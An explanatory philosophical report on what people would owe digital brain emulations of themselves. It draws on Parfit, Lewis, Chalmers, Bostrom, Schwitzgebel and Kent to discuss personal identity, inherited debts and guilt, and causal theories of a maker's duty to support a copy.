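# What people would owe digital copies of themselves, and limits on making such copies

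## What a digital copy of a person is

A digital copy of a person would be a running computer model of that person's brain, detailed enough to remember, think and act as the person would. Nobody has made one. Philosophers and economists have written about the prospect since at least the 1990s, partly because existing rules about who must support whom don't fit such a copy. It would begin to exist as an adult with a past, but it would own nothing unless somebody arranged otherwise.

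If a laboratory scanned a contract lawyer's brain without injuring her and then ran a model built from the scan, the resulting mind would remember her childhood, her law exams, her wedding and lying down in the scanner. It would also know contract law as well as she does. But she would still have her house, job and husband, and the copy would have none of these. Someone would have to pay for the computer running the copy from its first minute.

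Suppose a digital copy is made of a lawyer. It is unclear whether the copy would be her dependant or her competitor. If she ordered it, she might have to pay for its upkeep, but it is hard to say for how long, since the copy could start drafting contracts the next day. The answer may be different if her employer or a thief ordered it. It is also unclear whether she could agree, on the copy's behalf and before it exists, to its starting life poor or in debt, and whether anyone should be free to make even one such copy, or a thousand.

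In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes a similar pair, BioDave and DigiDave. He finds it natural to hold that BioDave keeps Dave's possessions and friends, while DigiDave presumably has some rights but no claim to these. This report assumes the same default for the lawyer and her copy, whether or not the copy is a different person from her.

### Scan, model, run

The procedure is called whole brain emulation, and the resulting model is called an *emulation*, upload or em. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, describe three steps. First, technicians scan a brain. They might turn it into a glass-like solid, cut it into thin slices and photograph each slice under a microscope, while software identifies the neurons and the connections (synapses) between them. Second, they combine this map with a library of neuroscience that specifies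 how each type of neuron and synapse behaves. Third, a powerful computer runs the resulting model, which can exist in a virtual world or control a robot body. The procedure requires understanding how the brain's parts work and connect, but not how the whole brain produces, for example, a legal argument.

Much of the difficulty is in the middle step. A wiring map gives the number of connections between neurons. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault explains in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that it lacks the exact strength and delay of each connection and the electrical properties of the cells, so modellers have to guess these, borrow them from the literature or fit them to data.

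So far researchers have mapped whole brains only in small animals, and their working models are rough. In September 2026 an international consortium published the wiring map of a male fruit fly's entire central nervous system, which has 166,700 neurons. The work took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour, according to the MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central nervous system* (2026). In *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) report that the largest piece of mouse or human brain mapped at this detail is about one cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a human brain. They also found no species in which anyone had recorded more than 90% of the neurons at once, cell by cell. In March 2026 the chief executive of a start-up, Eon Systems, seemed to confirm online that it had uploaded a fly. Carboncopies, a foundation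 that promotes brain emulation, answered that such claims need careful definitions and tests. Eon's own technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes the fly as a work in progress, and Mineault said in September that "we have not uploaded flies". Eon plans to emulate a mouse brain within two years, according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. A short summary of the 2025 survey, *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (2025), suggests that emulations of brains with under a million neurons could arrive within the decade. A human brain has about 86 billion, and the Allen Institute, a research institute with a scientist among the survey's contributors, thinks a human emulation is likely a few decades away.

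### Copies and imitations

A chatbot trained on the lawyer's emails, or an avatar with her face and voice, is not a copy in this sense. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a *simulation*, which matches a system's outputs by any means, from an *emulation*, which matches them by reproducing the system's internal causes at a chosen level of detail. Their example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely invent one. An emulation would either find the memory or report that it had none. A diary contains far too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain.

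Lifelike behaviour is therefore weak evidence that anyone has copied anything. One of the virtual flies that spread online in September 2026 appeared to play the video game Beat Saber, but its author said that he had overtrained it on a single track and that it failed on others. Mineault notes that in some other demonstrations, people had trained a very flexible control program on top of the wiring map, which made the map irrelevant.

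Laws on "digital replicas", discussed later with the right not to be copied, mostly concern likenesses of a face or voice. An imitation might still matter morally. In *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, Bostrom and Shulman (2023) think it "not obvious" whether present or near-term AI systems are to some degree conscious. But if the lawyer's chatbot had a claim on anyone, it would have it as an AI system of its own kind, not as someone who remembers being her.

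### Ways of copying, and who does it

The lawyer's painless scan is the simplest case to think about, but probably the least likely to come first. Zanichelli and colleagues describe mapping a brain at the level of synapses as inherently destructive, because researchers preserve, remove and slice the brain of a dead animal. Non-invasive scanners cannot pick out single neurons. Chalmers, writing a decade earlier, called a sufficiently detailed non-invasive scan the "holy grail" and saw no such technology coming soon. He also describes a gradual method, in which tiny devices learn to do what individual neurons do and replace them one at a time. This also destroys the original brain, unless the devices only record the neurons without replacing them.

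So the first human emulation may well come from someone who had already died or whom the scan destroys. Nobody would then remain to owe the emulation support, except perhaps through an estate. But destructive scanning only postpones the lawyer's problem, because an emulation is software, and anyone with access to it can duplicate it without harming it. If the emulated lawyer has taken over the house, the job and the marriage, and somebody then runs a second instance, there are again two minds with the same memories, and one of them has nothing.

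The word *copy* therefore means any running emulation of a person, whether it was made from that person's brain or from an earlier emulation. The *originator* is the person, biological or emulated, whose mind the copy reproduces. A *backup* is a stored copy that is not running, so it has no experiences, needs no income and costs only its storage. If the lawyer's emulation is lost in a fire and her family starts last week's backup, there is still one lawyer, missing a week's memories. If they start the backup while she is still running, there are two. The file is identical in both cases, but the decision to run it alongside her creates a new claimant.

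The *maker* is whoever decides on the copying, pays for it or carries it out, and need not be the originator. A law firm might buy the right to run fifty copies of its best draftswoman. A thief might steal her backup and start it on a hidden server, making her the originator of a copy she never wanted and may never hear of. Bostrom and Shulman draw a related distinction for artificial minds in general, placing a duty to consider a mind's welfare on both its original developer and whoever causes a particular instance to exist.

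The hardware often belongs to yet another party. A company that rents out computers may have had no say in the copying, but it can end the copy's life, or at least interrupt it, by cutting off the power if the rent is late. Bostrom and Shulman worry that somebody could create, imprison and mistreat a digital mind inside a private computer without anyone noticing, and they suggest that societies may need some counterpart to child protection services.

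### Why the copy would count

Any duty to a copy for its own sake rests on the assumption that a faithful emulation would have *moral status*. Bostrom and Yudkowsky use the philosopher Frances Kamm's definition, under which a being has moral status if it counts morally in its own right, so that some ways of treating it are permissible or impermissible for its own sake. Two properties are commonly used as the test: sentience, the capacity to have experiences such as pain, and sapience, a cluster of higher capacities such as self-awareness and responsiveness to reasons. On their account, a sentient machine as sapient as a normal adult would have the same full moral status as a human being.

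They support this with two principles. Under the *Principle of Substrate Non-Discrimination*, two beings have the same moral status if they function alike, have the same conscious experience and differ only in what they run on. Bostrom and Yudkowsky compare the opposite view, that being made of silicon matters morally, to the racist view that skin colour does. Under the *Principle of Ontogeny Non-Discrimination*, the same is true of two such beings that differ only in how they came into existence. They support this second principle with the example of human cloning, since even people who oppose it generally accept that a cloned baby would have the same moral standing as any other baby. Both principles are needed to cover the lawyer's copy, which runs on chips and began as a scan.

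Bostrom and Shulman restate the principles and list two possible exceptions to the first. One is Mary Anne Warren's view that relationships can raise a being's status, as with pets and human babies. The other is Shelly Kagan's view that a severely disabled human has a higher status than an animal with similar faculties, because the human could easily have had typical ones. Neither exception would much lower the standing of a copy with an adult's full capacities. People can also have different duties to beings of equal status. Parents owe their own child things they do not owe an exactly similar child next door, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky allow that the creators or owners of an artificial mind may have similar special duties to it.

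The first clause of each principle limits it to beings with *the same conscious experience*, but neither principle gives a reason to think that an emulation has any. Someone could therefore accept both and still deny the copy any standing. Chalmers calls such people biological theorists of consciousness. They hold that consciousness is essentially biological, so a non-biological system can no more have it than a simulated rainstorm can be wet. Functionalists hold that causal organisation matters, regardless of the material. Bostrom and Shulman side with the functionalists and state that emulations of sufficiently high fidelity would be conscious, naming work by John Searle and Ned Block as examples of the views they reject.

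Chalmers also argues for functionalism. He imagines surgeons replacing the lawyer's neurons one at a time with electronic parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, and at each stage she insists that she is conscious. If her consciousness is gone by the end, it either vanished when a single neuron was replaced or faded while she went on believing that nothing was missing. Chalmers finds both implausible, the second because it requires a conscious mind deeply out of touch with its own experience. He concludes that her consciousness would most plausibly last throughout, and that a full emulation would therefore be conscious too.

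The argument against fading seems the weaker half. The replacements are assumed to preserve everything that produces her reports, so she would report full consciousness whether or not she had it. A biological theorist can accept that her mind would then be badly wrong about itself. Chalmers also assumes, for the sake of the argument, that a computer can duplicate what the parts of a brain do, but real emulations might fall well short of that. Present models still largely omit neuromodulation, the chemical signalling that helps to set mood and alertness, and a copy that lacked it might be conscious and wretched. Still, a maker who cannot tell whether the copy feels anything has little justification for acting as though it feels nothing. If the biological theorists are right, the copy has no experiences that support could improve, and the remaining argument for owing it anything would depend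 on whether a person who reasons but does not feel can have moral status, which Bostrom and Yudkowsky leave open.

### How copying differs from having a child

Parents have to support the children they bring into the world, and this is the obvious model for what a copy's maker or originator might owe it. Bostrom and Yudkowsky warn against applying such norms to machine minds without examining them, because the norms developed around facts of human reproduction that need not hold for those minds. Most of the contrasts below follow their list.

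| | A child | A copy of an existing emulation |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Recombined genes of two parents | The whole mind of one originator |
| Time to make | Nine months | As long as it takes to copy the software |
| Time to adulthood | Fifteen to twenty years | None |
| Skills and knowledge | Must learn them | Has the originator's from the start |
| Character | Parents have limited influence | Known in advance, from the originator |
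| Can reproduce | After puberty | Immediately, given hardware |
| Feelings of those who make it | Evolved attachment, usually | Possibly none, if the maker is a firm |

A population of digital minds that can double in minutes or hours could outgrow any welfare system, a problem societies have never had to face. Bostrom and Shulman point out that profit-seeking firms and states may make digital minds without any of the sympathy that normally protects children. They want regulation to prevent the creation of minds whose lives would not be adequately good.

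Making a digital copy costs little, but running it may be expensive. The web edition of the survey *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a simulation on the scale of a human brain needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory. The leading graphics chips of that year held 288 gigabytes each, so a single copy would need about 3,500 to 10,400 of them for memory alone. Cheap copies therefore presuppose much better hardware, or much leaner models, than those of 2025. Even then, the expense would follow a different pattern from a child's. A newborn cannot support itself for many years, whereas the copied lawyer could start earning on her first day. But she would also owe rent on the computer from that day, and a month without work might be enough to leave her unable to keep running.

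## Whether a copy is another person to whom something can be owed

The lawyer could refuse her copy money by denying that anyone else is asking for it. Her argument would have two premises and a conclusion:

1. The copy is me.
2. Nobody owes support to himself or herself.
3. So I owe the copy nothing.

If a law firm ordered the copy, this argument gives the firm no excuse, since the firm is neither the lawyer nor the copy. Refuting the argument would not prove that the lawyer has to pay for the copy, because there are many other people she has no duty to support. If the argument is sound, she owes the copy nothing, but the copy also owns her house, because it is her and she owns the house. She can't use the premise that the copy is her to avoid paying its computer bills and then reject that premise when the copy asks to live in the house.

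### Whether the copy is the originator

The copy is like the lawyer, but the first premise requires them to be the same person. Chalmers illustrates the difference by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and has the same conscious states. If somebody killed the twin, Chalmers would survive, so even exact likeness does not make two people one. Most theorists of survival therefore look for some kind of continuity over time, though they disagree about which kind.

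Biological theorists hold that a person survives only if their brain or living organism survives intact. A digital copy preserves neither, so on this view it is somebody else from the start, and the lawyer's argument fails. Psychological theorists hold that a person survives through the right chain of memories, intentions and other mental states. Chalmers reports a 2009 survey of 931 professional philosophers, in which 17% accepted or leaned towards a biological view and 34% towards a psychological one.

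The psychological view looks more helpful to the lawyer, since the copy remembers her wedding as well as she does. But the woman who got up from the scanner remembers it too. If both are the woman who lay down, they are also the same person as each other, because two things identical to a third are identical. Chalmers finds this hard to accept, since by then the two may have quite different physical and mental states. The philosopher Derek Parfit, whose thought experiments shaped this debate, imagined a machine that scans him on Earth and builds a replica of him on Mars, but leaves him alive for a few more days. He concludes that he and the replica are two people in this Branch-Line Case, since he can talk to the replica, it feels nothing when he pinches himself, and it will live for another forty years after his fatal heart attack.

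Someone could still call the original and the copy one person with two bodies. Parfit considered that description for a case in which surgeons divide a person's brain between two bodies. Ulrich, in *Would an Upload Be Me, or Just a Copy*, an opinion piece for Carboncopies, accepts that if only the information in a brain counts, every copy is equally "you". He imagines a man who believes this and has himself scanned. His robotic twin goes on space adventures while he grows old and frail on Earth. If the man's theory were right, he shouldn't care which of them gets which life, but he feels that he got the worse deal. His resentment doesn't refute the theory, but it does show how little comfort anyone would get from being told that they are prospering elsewhere.

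Most psychological theorists avoid the problem with a no-branching clause, under which a later person is you only if nobody else is equally continuous with you. While the lawyer and her copy are both alive, neither is strictly the woman who was scanned. This result is odd, but it still makes them two people. Closest-continuer theorists avoid the odd result by identifying the earlier lawyer with the best candidate, which is the biological woman, and treating the copy as a new person. Under either rule, the copy would have been the lawyer if the scan had killed her. Chalmers notes that some philosophers find it unacceptable for a person's survival to depend on what happens to somebody else.

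Parfit instead concluded from branching that what matters in survival can be preserved without identity. He argued that it lies in Relation R, which consists of psychological connectedness and continuity, whatever their cause. Two stages of a life are *connected* if there are direct links between them, such as remembering an earlier experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and *continuous* if overlapping chains of such links join them. On his view, someone who divides into two people is neither of them afterwards, but should regard division as about as good as ordinary survival.

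This supports the opposite of what the lawyer wants. Before the scan, she has as much reason to care how the copy will fare in its first winter as how she will. After the scan, the two become less connected, because neither will remember what the other does from then on. They become more like two people who had the same childhood than like earlier and later stages of one life.

She might answer that "the lawyer" names a type, and that the type is doing well as long as one example, or token, of it is. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, discusses fifty replicas of Greta Garbo as she was at thirty, and agrees that one could describe them as tokens of one person-type. But a type is abstract, like a number, and cannot love anybody or run out of money, so if anyone in the lawyer's case is in need, it is a token.

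David Lewis agreed with Parfit about which relation matters, but wanted to keep the ordinary belief that identity matters too. Lewis (1983), in *Postscripts to "Survival and Identity"*, treats a person as something extended in time and made up of short-lived stages. If a person splits, there were two people all along, who shared their stages until the split, as two roads can share a stretch of tarmac before they fork. This seems to imply that two people are in the scanner before the split. Pomona College's *Lewis and multiple occupancy* (1999), a set of course notes, explains Lewis's reply that we count the two as one before the split because they have every stage in common at that time.

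On Lewis's account, the copy is a different person from the lawyer but not a new one, because it sat the law exams and bought the house in the same sense as she did. This contradicts her first premise and makes it harder to justify the copy starting with nothing.

Lewis also argues that a shared stage cannot want something for only one of the people who share it. Before the scan, the desire to survive therefore has to be plural, either a weak desire that at least one of them survive or a strong desire that all of them do. After the scan, the copy has stages that it shares with nobody, so it can want its own survival in the ordinary way. Deleting the copy could then frustrate that wish, even if the lawyer argues that it frustrates none of hers because she only ever wanted someone to carry on.

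| Account of survival | Lawyer and copy both alive | The scan killed the lawyer and one copy runs |
|---|---|---|
| Biological continuity | She is the earlier lawyer; the copy is someone else | The lawyer is dead; the copy is someone else |
| Psychological continuity without branching | Two people, neither strictly the earlier lawyer | The copy is the lawyer |
| Closest continuer | She is the earlier lawyer; the copy is someone else | The copy is the lawyer |
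| Relation R matters, not identity | Two people, each with the relation that matters | The copy has the relation that matters |
| Two people with a shared past | Two people, both of whom lived the earlier life | One person all along, who continues as the copy |

### Whether people can owe themselves support

Even if the lawyer is one person in two places, she still needs her second premise, that people cannot owe duties to themselves. The best-known argument for it comes from the philosopher Marcus Singer. *Obligations to Oneself*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets it out in three steps. Anyone who is owed a duty holds a right against the person who owes it. The holder of a right can give it up, which ends the duty. But people cannot release themselves from an obligation. A duty to oneself would therefore be a contradiction. If I owed myself five dollars, for example, I could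 cancel the debt whenever I liked, so it would not bind me.

A debt to oneself is empty because a single will controls both sides of it. That isn't true of the lawyer and her copy, even if we call them one person. She can announce that she waives her duty to pay for its computer, but the copy, which is about to lose power, has waived nothing, and she can't waive the duty on its behalf. Kant stated the same paradox but, as the encyclopedia quotes him, said the contradiction arises if the "I" that imposes the obligation and the "I" under it are taken in the same sense. The lawyer and her copy can't be taken that way. Singer's argument may well be sound for ordinary people, but it doesn't release the lawyer from her duty to the copy.

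Many philosophers reject his conclusion even for ordinary people. The most popular reply, according to the encyclopedia, is that some duties to oneself don't involve rights that anyone could waive. Kantians compare these duties to the duty to love one's neighbours because they matter. The neighbours can't release anyone from that duty, since they can't choose to stop mattering. Critics wonder whether something without rights or enforcement should be called a duty. Other philosophers think people have duties to themselves even if they can release themselves from them.

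Paul Schofield's version comes closest to the copy's situation. He argues that a young smoker owes it to her future self not to give herself lung cancer, because a person can make demands on herself from different points in her life. In a review, Baehni (2023) calls this the first compelling answer to Singer's objection. If a smoker can owe something to a self who doesn't exist yet, it is hard to see why the lawyer could owe nothing to a copy that already exists and can phone her. But Schofield's examples are duties not to harm one's future self or limit its choices, so they would more clearly support a duty not to start the copy in misery than a duty to pay its rent for years.

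In *Later Selves and Moral Principles*, Parfit (1973) compares a person's later self to another person. He contrasts the Simple View, on which identity is a deep fact beyond bodily and psychological continuity and holds completely or not at all, with the Complex View, on which identity consists only in those continuities and so comes in degrees, as a nation's survival does. Suppose a child has to bear some hardship so that he will be better off as an adult. On the Simple View, the same person bears the hardship and gets the benefit, so there is no unfairness. Someone who takes the Complex View might say that the benefit goes only to "his adult self", and might even object that this is unfair to the child.

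If a person's later self can be that much like another person, a copy living across town surely can be too. But Parfit also assumes that one can plausibly claim a morally important fact matters less when it holds to a lesser degree. His example is that people usually think they owe less to distant relatives than to close ones. If the lawyer's duty depended on how close the copy is to her, it would be strongest on the first day and weaken as the copy changed.

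If a person's duty to a copy rests on psychological closeness, it could fade to nothing over many generations of copies. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit imagines people who reproduce by splitting, like amoebae. Overlapping chains of memories and intentions connect the first of them, Eve, with Quinquagesima, the fiftieth person in the family tree. Yet Quinquagesima may have none of the memories, aims or traits that set Eve apart. She does inherit general abilities, such as speaking or swimming, and factual knowledge, such as how her people reproduce. Basing the duty on closeness would therefore protect copies least when they are most clearly separate people, which is a reason to base it on something else.

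### From a stored file to a separate life

A backup that nobody runs has no experiences, so nobody can owe it anything for its own sake. It can still matter to the person whose mind it records. In *Backup and Death for Humanlike AI*, Eric Schwitzgebel (2026) imagines Shriya, a conscious AI with a humanlike mind and a robot body, who backs herself up every year. If a villain deletes her backup, he wrongs her by putting her at risk, even if she never needs the backup and never finds out. Someone who deleted the lawyer's file would likewise wrong the lawyer rather than a copy.

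Suppose that the lawyer is already an emulation, and a technician runs a second instance of her for one second with identical inputs. It isn't clear that this creates another person. The physicist Adrian Kent (2019), in *Replication Ethics*, points out that if consciousness depends only on how a system processes information, two identical runs might amount to a single set of experiences. It is also hard to say what counts as running something twice, since we could imagine every wire in a computer divided lengthwise and describe the machine as several computers working in parallel. Even if there were two subjects for that second, stopping one would erase no memory that the other lacks.

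Some people might take this relaxed attitude to much longer runs. The economist Robin Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, imagines copies who run out of money and face eviction from their hardware. Many people would dread this as death. Others might compare it to being too drunk to remember a party, since they would lose only what had happened since the copying. Hanson expects the second attitude to prevail among emulations, because those who hold it will accept risky but profitable copying. His prediction does not show that the attitude is right.

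The comparison with a forgotten party fails for a copy that has lived apart from the lawyer for five years. It may have had its own career and marriage, and if someone switches it off, nobody else will remember living those years. Schwitzgebel suggests that such losses are a matter of degree. In one example, Shriya dies in a parachuting accident and is restored from a five-month-old backup, so her loss looks rather like amnesia. The loss would be more serious if the backup were ten years old, and much more like death if it dated from when she was five. By the same measure, knowing that the lawyer is still alive would console the copy about as much as a five-year-old backup would console a person about to die.

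When someone restores a backup after the originator's death, the originator can't support the copy, but the copy may not need support. In Schwitzgebel's story, the restored Shriya gets the first Shriya's possessions, and nobody else inherits. Lewis discusses nearly the same arrangement, a "survival insurance" in which technicians periodically record a person's mind and, after a fatal accident, play the latest recording into the blank brain of a new body. He thinks this satisfies the weak desire to survive but not the strong one. A biological theorist, who would say the lawyer is dead, could still accept the transfer of her house to the copy as a sensible inheritance rule. But if the backup dates from when the lawyer was five, the house goes to a child who needs a guardian.

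### Promises, debts, prizes and guilt

A copy also starts with a record of past conduct. Suppose the lawyer borrowed $10,000 from her brother and cheated on her taxes in the year before her scan. She and the copy would both remember doing so.

Parfit suggests that what someone deserves for a past crime may depend on how closely connected they are now to the person who committed it. He treats a criminal's later self as a kind of sane accomplice, who may be more or less involved. By that standard, the copy is as guilty as the lawyer was on the day of the scan, because the scan reproduced every relevant connection. Debts are different, since it would be absurd if copying the lawyer entitled her brother, who lent her $10,000, to $20,000. She and the copy can split the loan, but it is much less clear that guilt can be divided.

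Parfit distinguishes the person who makes a promise from the person who receives it. He thinks it plausible that I can bind only my present self, so a much-changed later self might not be bound by my promise. But I can certainly promise to help "you, and all your later selves". Suppose the lawyer's brother once promised in those terms to take her in if she ever went broke. The copy could then reasonably ask him to keep that promise.

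Parfit also describes a young Russian socialist who expects to inherit great estates and signs a document giving the land to the peasants. He can revoke it only with his wife's consent, and he makes her promise to refuse even if he later begs her. By middle age he has lost his ideals, and he begs her to consent. She may feel that she made the promise to the young man, and that her cynical husband can't release her from it. A scan leaves two successors to the earlier person. If the lawyer then told her brother to forget his promise, her copy could reply that the lawyer had given up only her own share of it.

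Hardly anyone would think that every commitment passes on like this. Parfit notes that it may make sense to believe that people inherit their parents' commitments, but that the belief that they deserve punishment for all their parents' crimes may not even be intelligible. He allows that someone could still hold either belief about later selves.

Schwitzgebel raises harder cases, in which the restored person doesn't remember what the original did. In one, the first Shriya promises in July to lecture in China and then dies, and the restored Shriya's memories stop in March. Schwitzgebel thinks the restored Shriya should perhaps keep the promise if the backup was five months old, maybe not if it was five years old, and presumably not if it restored her as a child. He also asks whether she should accept a Nobel Prize for work done after the backup, and whether she should go to prison for a crime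 the first Shriya committed in July.

She has a good argument against prison. If technicians had installed the March backup in a second body straight away, the second Shriya would bear no guilt for what the first one did in July. The actual case differs only in that the technicians waited. But a reader replied under the essay that this would make the law easy to game, because someone who doesn't mind being restored could commit a crime, destroy herself and return innocent. The reader would therefore punish the restored Shriya, and would allow a court to spread a punishment thinly over many copies, as long as the total still outweighs the expected gain from the crime. Both points can be right, because the reader's is about deterrence rather than what the restored Shriya deserves.

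Shriya's argument about the second body also applies to the lawyer and her copy once they live apart. Neither is guilty of what the other does after the scan. But a legal system might still hold each responsible for the other's acts. Hanson asks which copies should be punished for the crimes of any one of them, and says in a note that holding them all responsible would be viable, though perhaps not the best solution. If the punishment is a fine, the copies could insure themselves against each other's crimes. He also suggests that lenders might refuse anyone whose fellow copy has deliberately defaulted on a loan. Rules like these might make copies police each other, but insurance cannot cover a prison sentence, and a copy could be refused loans because of someone it had never met.

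### Many near-identical copies

If the law firm ran fifty copies of its draftswoman instead of one, it would matter whether fifty nearly identical lives count fifty times. Kent considers a choice between emulating one dying 21-year-old, Alice, N times and emulating N different people once each. All the lives would be equally good and sealed off from the outside world and each other, and every Alice would have exactly the same experiences. If one such life has value V and values simply add up, both options are worth NV. Copying Alice would then be the better choice, because it requires only one expensive scan.

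Kent finds this hard to accept. He distinguishes two rival intuitions, *replication inferiority*, which holds that N runs of Alice are worth less than N different lives, and *replication futility*, which holds that they are worth no more than a single run. He can't easily explain either by diminishing returns. People tire of oranges as they eat more of them, but no Alice knows about the others, and nobody outside observes them. Still, he says that if he were promised an extra year of life, learning that an exact duplicate of that year would also run elsewhere would add little, if anything, to his gratitude. The intuition may also partly be about fairness, since one person gets N lives and the others get none.

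He then adds small glitches to the copies, such as a pixel in the visual field that briefly changes shade. It would be strange if so little could turn one life's worth of value into two. Kent therefore proposes that value should vary smoothly with similarity. If d(L, L′) measures the distance between two lives, then

d(L, L′) < ε ⟹ |V(L) − V(L′)| < δ(ε),

where δ is continuous and δ(0) = 0. This says only that similar lives have similar value taken singly. One would also need a rule for the value of a whole group of lives, V(L₁, …, L_N), that depends on the distances between them. Kent sees where this could lead. If all possible lives fit into a suitably bounded space, a large enough population must contain some pair as close together as you like, and somebody could start discounting ordinary people for being too similar. He hopes that any sensible measure would put existing humans too far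 apart for that.

Kent asks which lives are worth creating, whereas a duty of support concerns copies that are already running. His arguments might give the firm a reason to copy fifty different lawyers instead of copying one lawyer fifty times, but they give it much less reason to neglect forty-nine of the copies it has. If fifty identical runs make up one set of experiences, cutting the power to forty-nine would deprive nobody. But if each copy has its own experiences and the repetition adds no value, the same rule ought to apply to suffering, and a thousand identical runs of one agonising day would be no worse than one. Kent discusses only lives that are good to have, and I doubt that many people who share his intuition about those would extend it to torture.

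Working copies wouldn't stay identical for long. Kent's glitches are tiny, and most of them have no lasting effects. Fifty copies of a draftswoman, each with a different client, would probably differ by more than that within a morning, and each would need its own share of the computer to keep running. On almost every view discussed here, once the copies can suffer separately, they have separate claims, whether or not any of them is strictly the woman who was scanned. Identity matters much more for deciding who owns her house and who has to repay her brother.

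## Why making a copy could create a duty to it

If a copy cannot pay for the computer it runs on, someone else has to, but its need doesn't settle who that should be. Most people think that anyone who can easily help a starving stranger should do so. They expect much more of parents, who must feed their own child even if a richer neighbour could do it more easily. A *support duty* is like the parents' duty in that it requires particular people to provide a copy with what it needs to live.

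Bostrom and Yudkowsky allow that creators may have special duties to the artificial minds they create, although origin makes no difference to moral status. Bostrom and Shulman add that a parent has at least two reasons not to harm their child, namely the child's moral status and the parental relationship. The moral status of the lawyer's copy would likewise give everyone a reason to treat it well. The person who made the copy, or the person it was copied from, would also have a parent's kind of reason only if that role is enough like becoming a parent.

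Philosophers disagree about how people become parents in the moral sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Parenthood and Procreation* (2012) sorts their answers into five groups, which base parenthood on genes, the work of carrying and raising a child, intention, causation, or the child's own interests. It also reports David Archard's distinction between parental obligations, to ensure that somebody provides for the child, and parental responsibilities, the daily work of raising it. An estranged, abusive father can have the obligations without the responsibilities. A copy needs no raising, so it would have to claim the obligations.

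Some theories of parenthood give a copy little claim on anyone. If only pregnancy makes someone a parent, copies have no parents. In *Toward a Pluralist Account of Parenthood* (2003), Bayne and Kolers point out that infants from an artificial womb would also be orphans on this view. Theories based on genes look more promising, since a copy resembles its originator far more closely than a child resembles its mother. But the philosopher Joseph Millum finds it inexplicable how stretches of DNA could justify a responsibility, and it is no clearer how a pattern of synapses could. On the strongest child-centred theories, any competent and willing adult could be the right parent for any child. That might help a copy if someone volunteers to care for it, but it wouldn't give the copy a claim on anyone who refuses.

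The remaining theories rest on what somebody did to the copy or agreed to do for it. Four cases help to compare them:

- **The self-copier.** The lawyer orders a copy of herself, pays for the scan and rents the computer.
- **The stolen scan.** She keeps a backup in case of accidents. A thief takes it and runs it on a hidden server.
- **The employee.** A law firm runs a copy of its draftswoman, with her agreement and at its own expense.
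- **The second generation.** The lawyer's copy, by now living its own life, makes a copy of itself.

The lawyer is both originator and maker in the first case, but only originator in the second. In the fourth case, the first copy is both, and the lawyer's role is something like a grandmother's.

### Causing someone to be in need

The causal account is the simplest:

1. Anyone who causes another person to be in need owes that person what it takes to meet the need.
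2. Whoever makes a copy causes a person to exist who needs a computer, electricity and an income.
3. So whoever makes a copy owes it these things.

People can cause something without intending or even foreseeing it. A couple who don't know that sex leads to pregnancy still cause their child's existence. Likewise, a technician who starts the lawyer's copy, thinking the file holds client records, would have caused the copy's need.

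Even some people who accept very few duties to help others find this argument convincing. *What Is the Libertarian Theory of Parental Obligations?* (2025) argues that parents' enforceable obligations come from having created peril, and it rejects the ideas that parents own their children, support them out of charity or have a voluntary contract with them. On its reasoning, a parent is like someone who pushes a stranger into a lake and then has to pull him out. A copy created with no savings and rent due would also be in peril from the start.

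A maker might answer that the copy should be grateful to exist. In *A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, Schwitzgebel and Garza (2015) call this the objection from existential debt. They imagine a robot with a human-grade mind that costs $1,000 to build and $10 a month to maintain. After two years, its builder would rather spend the $10 on a magazine subscription. When the robot protests, the builder replies that it owes its life to him and has had two good years.

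Schwitzgebel and Garza compare the builder to Ana and Vijay, who have a son and raise him happily until he turns nine, then decide they would rather buy a boat. They can't easily find anyone else to care for the boy, so they kill him painlessly, explaining that they would never have had him if they had known they would be paying until he was eighteen. Their excuse is monstrous, and Schwitzgebel and Garza think the builder's is no better. They argue instead that someone who intentionally creates such a mind takes on the burden of supporting it, or at least of sending it out with "a fair shot of leading a satisfactory existence".

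The example is a stronger argument against killing than for years of payments. Unlike Ana and Vijay, a copy's maker can also stop the program and keep the file. But if nobody ever restarts it, the copy is no better off than if he had deleted it. A 2014 blog post, *neuroethics in the era of advanced consciousness technologies*, gives snap judgements on a list of future dilemmas. It counts deleting a backup that has been run as murder and stopping one without its consent as assault. On that view, it would be wrong for a maker to pause a copy without its consent to avoid paying to run it.

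A maker can owe a duty to a copy that did not yet exist when the maker ordered it. Bostrom's *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* states that there is a moral reason not to set up a mechanism today that will harm someone who comes into existence tomorrow.

The harder problem for the causal account is that a person's existence has too many causes. A child might never have been born without the friend who introduced its parents or the grandparents who kept asking for a grandchild, but none of them has to support the child. A copy would have even more such causes, including the engineers who designed the scanner and the company that rented out the computer. In the case of the stolen scan, the lawyer is also a cause, because the scan would not have existed if she had not made a backup.

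A causal theorist could say that whoever makes the last free and informed choice to run a copy is responsible for it. The thief, the law firm and, in the second generation, the first copy would then be responsible, but the engineers and the victim of the theft would not. The technician who started a copy by accident would not be responsible either, unless carelessness is enough. Jason Hanna argues in *Causal parenthood and the ethics of gamete donation* (2019) that causal theorists have a promising reply to the problem of too many parents, but that this reply undermines their complaint that sperm and egg donors abandon their offspring. Similarly, a rule that clears the engineers may also clear the draftswoman, who only supplied a scan.

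Other critics think the whole approach is mistaken. *A lost cause?* sets three criteria for any causal account of parental obligation and finds fundamental problems for accounts that appeal to causal responsibility. The encyclopedia also reports Elizabeth Brake's objection that even if parents owe compensation for putting a child in a needy position, these "procreative costs" fall well short of what people expect of parents, which may include years of love and guidance. This is a serious objection to the causal account of parenthood but a weak one to the account of copying, because the lawyer's copy already had a childhood and would mostly be asking for compensation for its needy position.

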